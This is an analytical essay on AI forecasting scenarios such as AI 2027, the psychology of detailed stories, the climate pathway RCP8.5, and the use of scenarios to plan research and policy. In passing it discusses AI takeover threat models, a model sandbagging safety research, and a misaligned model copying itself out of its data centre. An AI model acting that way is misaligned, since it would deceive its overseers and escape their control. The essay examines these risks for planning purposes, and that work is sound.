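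Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first nine months of AI 2027 and found that computing power had mostly grown on pace with the story, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025, before AI 2027 came out. They were very unsure of this because companies reveal so little about training compute.

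If the guess is right and AI still reaches the abilities in the story at about the predicted time, better algorithms or more computing power spent while models answer would account for part of the progress that AI 2027 attributes to larger training runs. This would matter little for predicting when AI will automate research, but a government that plans to regulate only models trained with more than 10^27 operations could leave powerful models unregulated.

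### Why accurate early steps do not confirm the ending

AI 2027 has two endings, extinction and survival, which share every event up to the committee's vote in the autumn of 2027. Even if all those events happened on the predicted days, they would not be evidence for one ending over the other. Some critics accept the early chapters but reject both endings, and the events would not be evidence against their view either.

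A successful prediction supports a scenario only to the extent that rival accounts made it less likely. Suppose a reader gives even odds to an account in which AI systems take over and one in which people stay in control. The chance of seeing capable coding agents, rising revenue and faster research by the end of 2026 is 80 percent under the first account and 70 percent under the second. If all three happen, the reader should raise the probability of the takeover account from 50 to only 53 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.5).

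Epoch AI gives a real example in its study of how well forecasters predicted AI progress in 2025. On average, forecasters who expected human-level AI later also predicted slower progress on benchmarks. But some of them expect scores to rise just as quickly, and doubt that the scores are good evidence of AI's ability to do real work. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs. Rising scores can't settle that disagreement, because both sides predicted them.

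Evidence that a model was deliberately underperforming on safety research would be more informative. If the chance of finding such evidence were 40 percent under the takeover account and 5 percent under the other, finding it would raise a reader's probability for the takeover account from 50 percent to about 89 percent. In AI 2027, the company's staff find an inconclusive sign of this kind only shortly before the committee has to vote.

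## What happens when one scenario dominates

If the early steps of AI 2027 come true, that is only weak evidence for its endings, but readers who see it happen may start to believe the endings too. Psychologists have found several reasons why a detailed story can seem far more likely than it is. This matters most when a whole field has the same story in mind. AI 2027 came close to being that story in 2025, and RCP8.5, a pathway of very high emissions, was that story in climate research for years.

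### Why detail persuades

Every added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to happen. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10), so a reader can correctly judge each step likely and still be wrong to expect the ending.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people overlook this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more likely, but 85 percent of the students chose it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

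Professional forecasters did much the same with world events. At a 1982 conference, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to picture. Scenario writers add causes like this on purpose, since a story without them is little use for planning.

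Psychologists have argued about what these answers mean. In *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited* (1999), Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer suggested that many people take "probable" in the Linda question to mean something closer to "plausible". That explains the forecasters' answers less well, because they gave numbers and each saw only one version of the question.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make this error less often when they estimate counts instead of percentages. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 percent of the students gave the second group the higher figure, though it is part of the first. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, about 25 percent did.

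Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even to people who have learned nothing new about it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

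Reading several scenarios can help, but it has side effects. Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) found that working through scenarios tended to widen the ranges people give for uncertain quantities, which are usually too narrow. Schoemaker's explanation was that people's tendency to believe coherent stories offset their overconfidence, so they took seriously outcomes they had been too confident to consider.

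In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that when he led experts through detailed scenarios for the countries they studied, they raised the probability of one future after another until the total exceeded 100 percent. The most open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters, were the most prone to this. For example, an expert might rate four mutually exclusive futures at 40, 35, 30 and 25 percent. These add up to 130 percent, so at least one is too high, and they leave no room for a fifth future.

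In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) apply such research to officials who use fictional scenarios to plan for AI in war. They warn that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to anchor on its initial estimates, because they never properly reconsider them. Fear also leads people to confuse what could happen with what probably will.

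A dominant scenario can also make a different disaster more likely. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Governments that prepare for a surprise attack keep weapons on hair-trigger alert and organise their decisions around speed, both of which make it easier to start a war by accident.

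The laboratory questions show the likely direction of the error, but they were only a few lines long, so they can't show how far a story as long as AI 2027 shifts its readers' beliefs.

### Who read AI 2027

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, and 166,000 watched one interview with two of the authors. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, recommended the scenario but added that nobody can predict the future. Axios reported that US Vice President JD Vance had read it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

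These figures measure how much attention a scenario received, which is different from how much influence it had. A vice president can read a scenario without changing any policy, and readers can draw opposite lessons from the same story. One might conclude that the United States should slow down, and another that it must not let China catch up.

### How the most likely year became a prediction

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. By February 2025, two months before publication, his median had moved to 2028, according to AI Futures Project. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the story's events by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes. The team could still defend the date because everyone on it thought 2027 was at or near the most likely year.

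The most likely year for AGI to arrive can still be quite unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, and 10 percent in each of 2029 and 2030, with the remaining 45 percent spread over later years. In this forecast, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80 percent chance that AGI arrives later. The median is 2030, when the running total passes 50 percent.

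Little of this fits into a title or a headline. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, and one headline on the interview was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

The confusion grew when the team published a new forecasting model in December 2025. AI Futures Project criticised press reports about it, some of which implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Others compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, which makes a forecast appear to move even if it hasn't. Several also attributed the default dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but those dates came from Lifland's assumptions.

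These mistakes can add up. Someone who compared 2027 with Lifland's January 2026 median of 2035 would report a delay of eight years, but Lifland had moved his median by about three and a half years since the scenario came out. Kokotajlo had moved his by about two and a half.

The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. In November 2025 it added a clarifying note to the scenario's foreword. It also changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default. Lifland concedes in the AXRP interview that the name made people focus on dates more than the team had anticipated. He still thinks the effect was good overall, because many readers came to accept that AGI could arrive soon.

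Other readers felt misled. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told people they could rest more easily, and described how angry Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was that he had believed the story. By November 2026, the authors again thought that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027. Anyone who had relaxed because of the "postponement" had mistaken a revised median for a guarantee of extra time.

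### One story and no odds

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), Marcus objects that AI 2027 includes no other scenarios and no estimate of how likely the alternatives are. He compares its readers to the people who answered the Linda question, and thinks the thriller writing persuades them more than the forecasting does.

Marcus then supposes that the race ending needs eight unlikely things to happen, each independent of the others and each with a 5 percent chance, which he considers generous. The probability of all eight is 0.05^8, or about 1 in 26 billion.

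The result depends almost entirely on the chance assigned to each step. If each step had an 80 percent chance, the total would be about 17 percent. Marcus also assumes, only for simplicity, that the steps are independent. They aren't, since a company whose AI is already excellent at research is more likely to make the next breakthrough, so the assumption lowers his estimate.

His calculation also gives the probability of one exact story. An equally detailed account of a peaceful 2035 would come out just as unlikely. Suppose AI could take over in 1,000 mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each story would be very unlikely, but the chance of a takeover would be 10 percent. Marcus is right that nobody should expect events to follow AI 2027 closely, but this is little evidence about whether AI will take over.

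His complaint about missing alternatives is partly fair. AI 2027 has two endings, as he acknowledges in a footnote, and Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote the second partly because a single ending might have made them seem too confident. But both endings follow the same breakthroughs on the same dates, so neither shows what a slower decade would look like.

AI 2027 includes some likelihoods, but not where most readers would see them. Marcus himself praises an appendix on when AI might surpass the best human coders. Its three forecasts all allow for much later dates, and only one gives even odds of this happening by 2027. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI would acquire the particular goals it has in the story.

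Lifland also admits to the bias that Max Harms had pointed out, in which a writer who always picks the most likely next event leaves out too many surprises. He thinks the team probably should have included more surprises, but he expected critics to attack any particular one as far-fetched.

In the scenario's foreword, Kokotajlo and colleagues had defended writing a single concrete story. They argued that writing out the whole picture raises questions and reveals connections that a vaguer account would hide. They also argued that it gives critics something definite to disagree with, so people can check years later who was right. They invited rival scenarios and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. These are good reasons to write such a story, but they don't address Marcus's worry about what happens when people read only that one.

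Marcus also thinks the scenario will speed up the race that its authors want to slow. Stories of imminent AGI help companies such as OpenAI raise money, he argues, and a plot about rivalry with China strengthens the hawks in both countries. This resembles how surprise-attack scenarios led to hair-trigger alerts. But Marcus offers no evidence that any investor or official acted on AI 2027, and both the investment and the rivalry were well under way before it appeared. He makes a stronger point when he notes that the story never seriously considers cooperation with China. The same group made cooperation the centre of AI 2040 a year later.

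He himself expected AI agents that help with research to remain at the demonstration stage for years, but by October 2026 METR was tentatively attributing most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance.

### The rivals that followed

The first rival story, "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline" by a writer called Yitzi, appeared within weeks. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests together delay the explosion in AI research until the 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that this could happen, and gave such shocks as one reason their median dates were later than their most likely year. If a crash, a war and serious unrest each had an independent 30 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 66 percent (1 − 0.7^3).

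Lunt thought the AI 2027 scenario was very inaccurate and published his own forecasts in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, so that he could claim credit at Christmas 2027 if he was right. Max Harms, writing for MIRI, went through the scenario section by section and sketched alternatives.

AI 2027 also offered bets. The researcher Jan Kulveit bet that it would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story. He wins $100 if the judges decide in April 2028 that he is right, and pays $800 if they decide he is wrong. The bet makes sense for him only if he is more than about 89 percent confident (800 ÷ 900), a much clearer statement of doubt than most critics gave.

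Lifland told AXRP that he was disappointed by the alternative scenarios people submitted, especially given how much attention AI 2027 received. They were less exciting than the team had hoped, and few writers built on AI 2027 in any depth.

The responses also stayed close to the original. Yitzi and Lunt both kept 2027 in their titles, even though Yitzi's point was that the intelligence explosion would come later. Kokotajlo and colleagues noticed that most of the bets people proposed were essentially about whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. They asked instead for conditional bets on what would happen if there was one. This looks like anchoring, although people may simply have assumed from the title that the question was about 2027.

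More independent scenarios exist, including the Centre for Future Generations' set of five, but the ones that spread widely have tended to be single dramatic stories. In *AI Speculative Fiction Trend Raises Concerns About Real-World Influence*, Pearl lists "Europe 2031" and "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which he blames for a fall in share prices. Researchers could move from one dominant story to another every year without ever comparing two of them.

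### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

One concentration pathway came to dominate climate research even though researchers had four from the start. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, attributes this to a delay. Climate modellers needed new pathways by 2010 for an IPCC report due in 2013. The matching accounts of how society might develop would take longer, so the modellers and the researchers writing those accounts worked in parallel and planned to combine their results before the report. The accounts came out in 2017, about five years late. In the meantime, modellers used pathways with no consistent social assumptions behind them.

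RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways that came from a model run without climate policy, so it was the obvious choice for researchers who wanted to show what would happen if governments did nothing. But the designers had picked it as a high-end case. More than 90 percent of the no-policy scenarios in the literature had lower emissions, and the designers stressed that they had not assigned a likelihood to any of the pathways.

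Keywan Riahi and colleagues described RCP8.5 as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning that it was at the high end of the business-as-usual range. Many readers remembered only "business as usual", and hundreds of papers then used that label for RCP8.5. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

Scientists also had good reasons to use RCP8.5. Strong warming stands out from natural variation, so a model run with high emissions makes the effects of climate change easier to detect. Scientists could also compare their results with older studies, which had used similar scenarios. Neither reason depends on RCP8.5 being likely, but each new study made it more familiar.

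Researchers disagree about how unlikely RCP8.5 was. Hausfather reports that emissions this high would require about 6.5 times as much coal use in 2100 as in 2019, which works out to growth of roughly 2.3 percent a year for eight decades. In one survey, energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5 percent chance even assuming no climate policy. But a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus put the chance of *exceeding* it by 2100 at 35 percent.

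In January 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the "business as usual" label was misleading. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected the same month in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020). He saw their article as continuing an earlier essay in which Hausfather had argued that business as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming, rather than the 3 to 5°C typically cited from IPCC projections.

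Most defenders of RCP8.5 don't claim it was the likely future. The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* accepts that such high emissions are unlikely but considers the scenario important for modelling future impacts, especially local ones. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped design the pathways, told Hausfather that the climate could also reach RCP8.5's level of heating with lower emissions, for example if thawing tundra released large amounts of methane. An engineer designing a sea wall may reasonably want to know about that case.

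The IPCC similarly found in 2022 that high-end scenarios were very useful for exploring high-end risks but advised against presenting them as business as usual, as quoted in Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*. Both sides could have accepted this from the start, because the dispute was mostly about the "business as usual" label.

### How the next climate scenarios handle it

Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider emissions as high as RCP8.5's implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have not followed the pathway. Some critics reply that RCP8.5 was never very plausible. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* argues that both accounts can be true. In 2019, van Vuuren said that RCP8.5 had looked more plausible when the team designed it, around 2010.

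The new set has seven scenarios with plain names.

| Scenario | Course of emissions |
|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back current climate policies |
| High-to-Low | Close to High at first, then deep cuts after mid-century |
| Medium | Current policies continue |
| Medium-to-Low | Stronger action begins late and reaches net zero by 2100 |
| Low | Cuts are likely to keep warming below 2°C |
| Very Low | Emissions fall as fast as is plausible |
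| Low-to-Negative | Warming overshoots 1.5°C by more, then large-scale carbon removal brings it down |

Someone who wants to show where current policies lead can now use the Medium scenario instead of the most extreme one. Hausfather puts warming in 2100 at 2.9°C in Medium and 3.3°C in High, while the highest scenarios in the previous three IPCC assessments all reached about 4.6 to 4.9°C. Even Medium has a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150.

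Van Vuuren and colleagues still don't give probabilities, because methods for estimating them depend on judgements that the research community doesn't share. They require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. Readers can therefore tell that High is not the central case, but not whether its chance is one in five or one in fifty.

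In May 2026, President Trump celebrated the end of RCP8.5, a dominant climate scenario, and claimed that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted it was wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, point out that the IPCC had published no such admission and doesn't develop or own the scenarios. The new scenarios also contain bad news, because they show that a large overshoot of 1.5°C is now unavoidable. But RCP8.5 had been mislabelled for years, which made it easy to present a routine update as an admission of error.

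The new names may not prevent the same kind of misuse. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, thinks the misuse of RCP8.5 grew because nobody corrected the first mistakes, and he fears that people will misuse the new High scenario in the same way. His example is a September 2026 newspaper article that called the new scenarios "forecasts". Hausfather, who had been explaining the RCP8.5 mistake since 2019, co-wrote the article.

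### Do several scenarios help?

The climate case shows that having a set of scenarios is not enough if only one of them can serve a particular purpose. The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios have a similar weakness. They differ widely, but only *Take-off* leads to superintelligence. A researcher who studies superintelligence would have to use it every time, and might soon treat its other details, such as which countries take part, as part of the definition. Two or three quite different routes to superintelligence would help that researcher more than another scenario in which progress stalls.

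Montgomery and Nelson describe ways that presenting several scenarios can distort judgement. Decision-makers often still anchor on one scenario, and they tend to accept or reject each one based on how well it fits their existing beliefs. Having more scenarios can also make it harder to judge how likely each one is, particularly if they all address the same question. When a government agency commissions a study of specific futures, those futures may come to seem more probable just because someone has studied them. This fits Tetlock's results, but Montgomery and Nelson draw mainly on general research into judgement and did not test planners.

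They advise planners to spread their attention over many scenarios, including commonplace ones, and to avoid heroic assumptions about technology, such as an imminent "singularity", a point at which technological progress runs out of human control. The second piece of advice can backfire. A planner who applied it strictly in 2020 might have dismissed any scenario in which AI was doing much of the research at an AI company by 2026.

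### Do stated probabilities help?

Both dominant scenarios came with warnings. RCP8.5's designers attached no likelihood to it, and AI 2027 gave median dates later than 2027 in a footnote. Fewer readers saw these warnings than saw the label "business as usual" for RCP8.5 or the year in AI 2027's title. Publishing probabilities will probably do little good unless people repeat them whenever they name the scenario.

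Expressing forecasts as counts may make the alternatives to a dominant scenario harder to ignore. At the time of the AXRP interview, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030, and Lifland thought Kokotajlo still gave about a 20 percent chance to AGI arriving by the end of 2027. Out of 100 possible futures, AGI would arrive by the end of 2027 in about 20, between then and 2030 in about 30, and later in the other 50. These counts make it hard to mistake the forecast for a firm prediction of 2027 or an assurance that AGI won't arrive before 2030. The heart attack experiment suggests that people reason better about counts, though it tested a different kind of question.

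People may disregard even a clear probability when a story is frightening enough. Montgomery and Nelson cite the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials treated even a 1 percent chance of a threat as a certainty. They connect it with the US government's fixation on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

The name is easier to fix. Readers can tell from the label "High" where a climate scenario lies within its set, whereas they learn only a date from "AI 2027". The AI Futures Project's next scenario, AI 2040, also has a year in its title, but the year is a target for delaying superintelligence rather than a forecast of its arrival.

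### Does scheduled revision help?

Climate modelling groups adopt new scenarios every six to seven years, which gives them a regular but slow way to drop a bad one. By 2017 researchers had published criticism of RCP8.5's plausibility, but its replacement did not come out until 2026. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that the previous round took from 2015 to 2020 to turn emissions figures into finished climate runs, so the first five years of the projections were already in the past. If AI researchers followed that schedule, they would now be replacing scenarios written before ChatGPT.

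A schedule should also make revisions look routine, but the reaction to the new climate scenarios suggests that it doesn't always do so. The scenarios were released as part of a regular cycle, after several rounds of public review, and the president still presented them as an admission of error.

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts several times a year, but AI 2027 keeps its original dates, because moving its main events would mean rewriting much of the plot. A writer could avoid such rewriting by dating events relative to a milestone, so that a theft happens "two months before AI automates coding" rather than in February 2027. But the story would be harder to prove wrong, because nobody could score its events until the milestone was reached.

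## Using scenarios to choose research and compare plans

Researchers and governments have to act before anyone knows whose AI timeline is right. Scenarios can help them even if none comes true. Researchers can use the steps in a scenario to find work to do now, and planners can use a set of scenarios to check how a policy would fare if they have guessed wrong about the future.

### From steps to a research agenda

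For each step in a threat scenario, researchers can look for something to measure, a safeguard to build or an uncertainty to reduce. The hospital scenario gives an agenda like this:

| Step | Type of work | Project |
|---|---|---|
| A gang rents an AI agent | Safeguard | The AI company checks who its customers are |
| The agent finds a flaw | Measurement | Researchers test the agent on copies of hospital software |
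| The gang reaches the records undetected | Uncertainty | Testers stage break-ins and count how often staff notice |
| The backups fail | Safeguard | Hospitals keep offline copies and practise restoring them |

A step that several scenarios share is a good place to start. Suppose gangs cause 600 cancelled operations a year, employees who sell their passwords cause 300, and mistakes by a hospital's own AI agent cause 100. Only the gangs need a software flaw, but in all three cases surgeons cancel operations only if the backups fail. Halving the failure rate of backups would prevent 500 cancellations a year, while halving the rate at which gangs find flaws would prevent 300. The backups should come first unless they cost much more to fix, even though AI researchers may find the flaws more interesting.

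Larger scenarios share steps too. In AI 2027, China steals an AI model. Max Harms expects a misaligned model to copy itself out of its data centre. Criminals might also steal a model to run it without safeguards. Strict limits on how much data can leave a data centre would make all three harder.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities proposed a team to make such comparisons. The team would study events such as a war between the United States and China, or strong evidence that AGI is less than a year away. It would ask how AI safety organisations would respond, then look for gaps that appear in many scenarios.

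A shared step isn't always the best target, because other people may already be working on it. The result also depends on which scenarios are in the set, as with the overlooked attack on drug pumps.

Researchers can also look for the steps in an attack that take the most resources. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI. The study counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the resources for an attack, and measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps. An AI that halves the work in a step that takes 40 percent of a gang's effort saves the gang 20 percent, while an AI that takes over a 2 percent step entirely saves only 2 percent.

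Even if an experiment could greatly change the estimate of risk, it is useful to a planner only if the result could change a decision. If backups are the best purchase whether staff notice 60 or 95 percent of break-ins, the hospital can buy them without staging break-ins to measure the rate.

### From a ransomware attack to a safeguard

A scenario can help an AI company choose what to test. One of SaferAI's ransomware models covers attacks in which criminals also threaten to publish the victim's data. It links a rise in these attacks to AI that solves nearly all of the BountyBench tasks, so a company could run BountyBench on every new AI system before release.

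Murray and colleagues don't extend this case to a safeguard, so the rest of the example is invented. Suppose a new model solves nearly all the tasks. The company gives it first to security teams, who spend two months fixing the flaws it finds. The company then releases a version that refuses to attack systems the user doesn't own. Testers posing as criminals try the same tasks with this version to see how much help they can still get.

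Murray and colleagues also explain how to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough. Suppose a regulator will accept $500 million a year in harm from all AI-enabled ransomware, and the kind of attack in the scenario accounts for about a fifth of that harm. The limit for the scenario is then $100 million a year. If the risk model predicts $250 million without safeguards, the safeguards have to prevent at least 60 percent of the harm. The one-fifth share is the least reliable of these numbers because nobody has modelled the other attacks.

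### What counts as success

To compare plans, planners need to decide which uncertainties matter. Convergence Analysis uses the term *strategic parameters* for features of the world that determine which plans make sense, such as when transformative AI arrives and how hard alignment is. One group may be able to change a feature that another has to treat as fixed. For example, a small charity has to accept existing international safety standards, but a government can negotiate new ones.

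Convergence Analysis cites Anthropic as a company that planned around a single parameter, the difficulty of making AI safe. Anthropic wanted to develop better safety techniques and better tests of how safe an AI system is. If making AI safe is easy, the techniques help developers build useful systems and the tests show that those systems are safe. If it is hard but possible, the techniques may prevent a catastrophe. If it is impossible, the techniques will fail, but the tests can help convince others of the danger.

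This is a good argument for the research, which has some use in all three scenarios. It is a weaker argument for building powerful AI models at the same time, because that would be hard to defend if safety turned out to be impossible.

Planners also need a goal. A threat model describes an outcome to avoid, but a plan that avoids one catastrophe may make another more likely. In a 2024 essay, Convergence Analysis therefore asked people in AI governance to state their *theory of victory*, a term from military planning. A theory of victory describes an endgame in which the risk of existential catastrophe from AI stays negligible, and a believable strategy for getting there.

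This is a demanding standard. Even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year compounds to about 63 percent over a century (1 − 0.99^100). The endgame should also leave people free to change their minds later, which rules out a safe but permanent dictatorship. And the strategy has to specify what people should do, so hoping for an unexpected technical barrier to AI progress doesn't count.

The essay discusses three theories of victory without choosing between them:

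- **Moratorium:** countries agree to stop AI development beyond a certain level.
- **AI Leviathan:** a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, has the power to keep everyone safe.
- **Defensive acceleration:** developers advance protective uses of AI faster than harmful ones.

Convergence Analysis expects a robust theory to be a set of conditional plans, such as a moratorium if alignment proves very hard and defensive acceleration if it doesn't. It suggests that, until people know which conditions hold, they do work that would help under several theories, such as raising public awareness of the risk.

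Some policies help one theory at the expense of another. Concentrating the world's AI chips in one government project might help create a Leviathan, but it would leave fewer chips for defensive work elsewhere. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues similarly argue in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that the right policy goals depend heavily on a person's overall view of how to get through the transition to powerful AI.

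### Three strategies for governing AI

Convergence Analysis has also compared strategies across a grid of scenarios. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* considers how soon AI will be able to replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task, and how hard alignment will be. Under *cooperative development*, national and international rules favour trustworthy developers, who spread defensive AI widely. Under *strategic advantage*, the United States or a group of allies takes over its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first. The remaining strategy is a *global moratorium*. In simplified form, these are the preferred strategies:

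| Time until such AI | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Mostly cooperative development, with much stronger oversight | Moratorium |
| Less than 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |

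If such AI arrives around 2027, an extremely short timeline, the analysis leans towards a moratorium even if alignment is fairly easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse or conflict. Given Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 forecasts, this case is no longer a remote possibility.

The comparison assumes that all three strategies are feasible. It also describes a moratorium as the hardest to bring about, so the strategy it ranks first in the most urgent scenarios is the one governments are least likely to adopt. To account for feasibility, a planner could multiply each strategy's benefit by its chance of adoption. With invented scores, a moratorium worth 90 points with a 10 percent chance of adoption has an expected value of 9, while cooperative rules worth 30 points with a 60 percent chance have an expected value of 18.

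The strategies also differ in how easily governments could change course. Governments that began with cooperative rules could tighten them into a moratorium if alignment proved harder than expected. Moving from a race to cooperation would be much more difficult, because the rivals would trust each other less by then. Someone unsure which box in the table is right therefore has a reason to start with cooperative development, even if another strategy looks slightly better.

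### Three rules for choosing a plan

The grid shows which strategy is best in each scenario. A planner who doesn't know which scenario will occur needs a rule for combining the results, and sensible rules can lead to different choices.

Suppose a health ministry can afford one plan against AI-enabled attacks. It can repair hospital software faster, train staff to work on paper when computers fail, or split the money evenly between the two. The invented figures show how many operations each plan would save in a year.

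| Plan | Amateurs use known flaws | Skilled gangs use known and new flaws | Attackers use only new flaws | Average | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster repairs | 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 533 | 0 | 400 |
| Paper procedures | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| Even split | 700 | 500 | 200 | 467 | 200 | 300 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's result and the best result any plan achieves in the same scenario. If the attackers are amateurs, paper procedures save 400 operations and faster repairs would have saved 1,000, so paper procedures have a regret of 600 operations. Faster repairs have the best average, paper procedures have the best worst case, and the even split has the smallest maximum regret.

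A ministry that chooses the plan with the **best average** result treats the three scenarios as equally likely, and accepts a loss in one scenario for an equal gain in another. If it has real probabilities, it can use them to weight the scenarios. For example, if the other two scenarios are equally likely, paper procedures do better than faster repairs once the chance of attacks that use only new flaws exceeds 50 percent. The even split always scores halfway between those two plans, so it can never be the only best choice under this rule. It appeals to people who particularly want to avoid being badly wrong.

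The **best worst case** rule, called maximin, ignores how likely each scenario is. The ministry would choose paper procedures even if the chance of attacks using only new flaws were one in a thousand. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, says such decisions are often too conservative. The rule also fails if no plan helps in the worst scenario. If attackers cut the power and no plan saves any operations, all three plans have a worst case of zero, so the rule can't choose between them. The same would happen in a comparison of AI policies if the scenarios included an extinction that none of the policies could prevent.

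The **smallest maximum regret** rule is unaffected by a hopeless scenario, because every plan has zero regret in it. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses this rule to choose a climate policy across 100 models. But the result depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose the ministry also considers disconnecting every hospital at the first alarm, which would save 900 operations if attackers used only new flaws and none otherwise. None of the three rules would select this plan, but adding it to the list raises the even split's maximum regret to 700. The maximum regret of paper procedures stays at 600, so the ministry would switch to paper procedures.

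In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues compare these rules with several others, including one that counts the scenarios in which a plan meets a minimum standard. This rule is close to the usual meaning of a robust strategy, but its result depends largely on the standard chosen. If the ministry requires 200 saved operations, paper procedures and the even split both pass in every scenario, but if it requires 500, paper procedures fail in all of them.

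McPhail and colleagues suggest choosing the rule to suit the decision. A minimum standard suits a city that must not run out of water, and regret suits one that wants to avoid building reservoirs it won't need. They also suggest more cautious rules when failure would be severe, which favours those rules for AI catastrophes. If one plan beats another in every scenario, it ranks higher under all these rules, so planners can discard the worse plan before arguing about which rule to use.

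Software can compare plans across far more than three scenarios. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends robust decision making, a method that tests plans against hundreds of possible futures to find where they fail. Mengesha also proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record their planned responses to scenarios in a shared library.

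Such a registry could reveal plans that look sensible separately but would fail together. A hospital might plan to disconnect its computers when the AI company warns it of an attack, while the company plans to issue a warning when a hospital reports one, so each would wait for the other. Mengesha suggests that organisations could post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

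### Scenario scrutiny

Comparing plans in a table requires a score for each result, but many AI proposals are too vague to score. The AI Futures Project has a simpler test, which it calls scenario scrutiny. A proposal's author tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, and looks for the point where the story stops being plausible.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies this to AI liability, the idea that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause. Suppose the US Congress passes a strict liability law in 2026, and events then follow AI 2027 until OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

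The law may have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it has little effect on this decision. The company fears losing the race more than being sued, and courts may no longer exist to hear the case if an AI takes over.

The same law works much better in the hospital scenario. Hospitals could sue the company that rented its agent to the gang, so the company would have a reason to check its customers. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability may suit people who worry mainly about misuse and could be one useful part of a larger package. It criticizes people who expect a race to build misaligned AI but still propose liability as the answer.

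Scrutiny can also show that a plan conflicts with its own assumptions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for an American race to superintelligence. Supporters of the race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But under those assumptions, a rival about to lose would have a strong reason to attack first. The paper concludes that the race would increase the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining democracy.

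### Whether an author can rig the story

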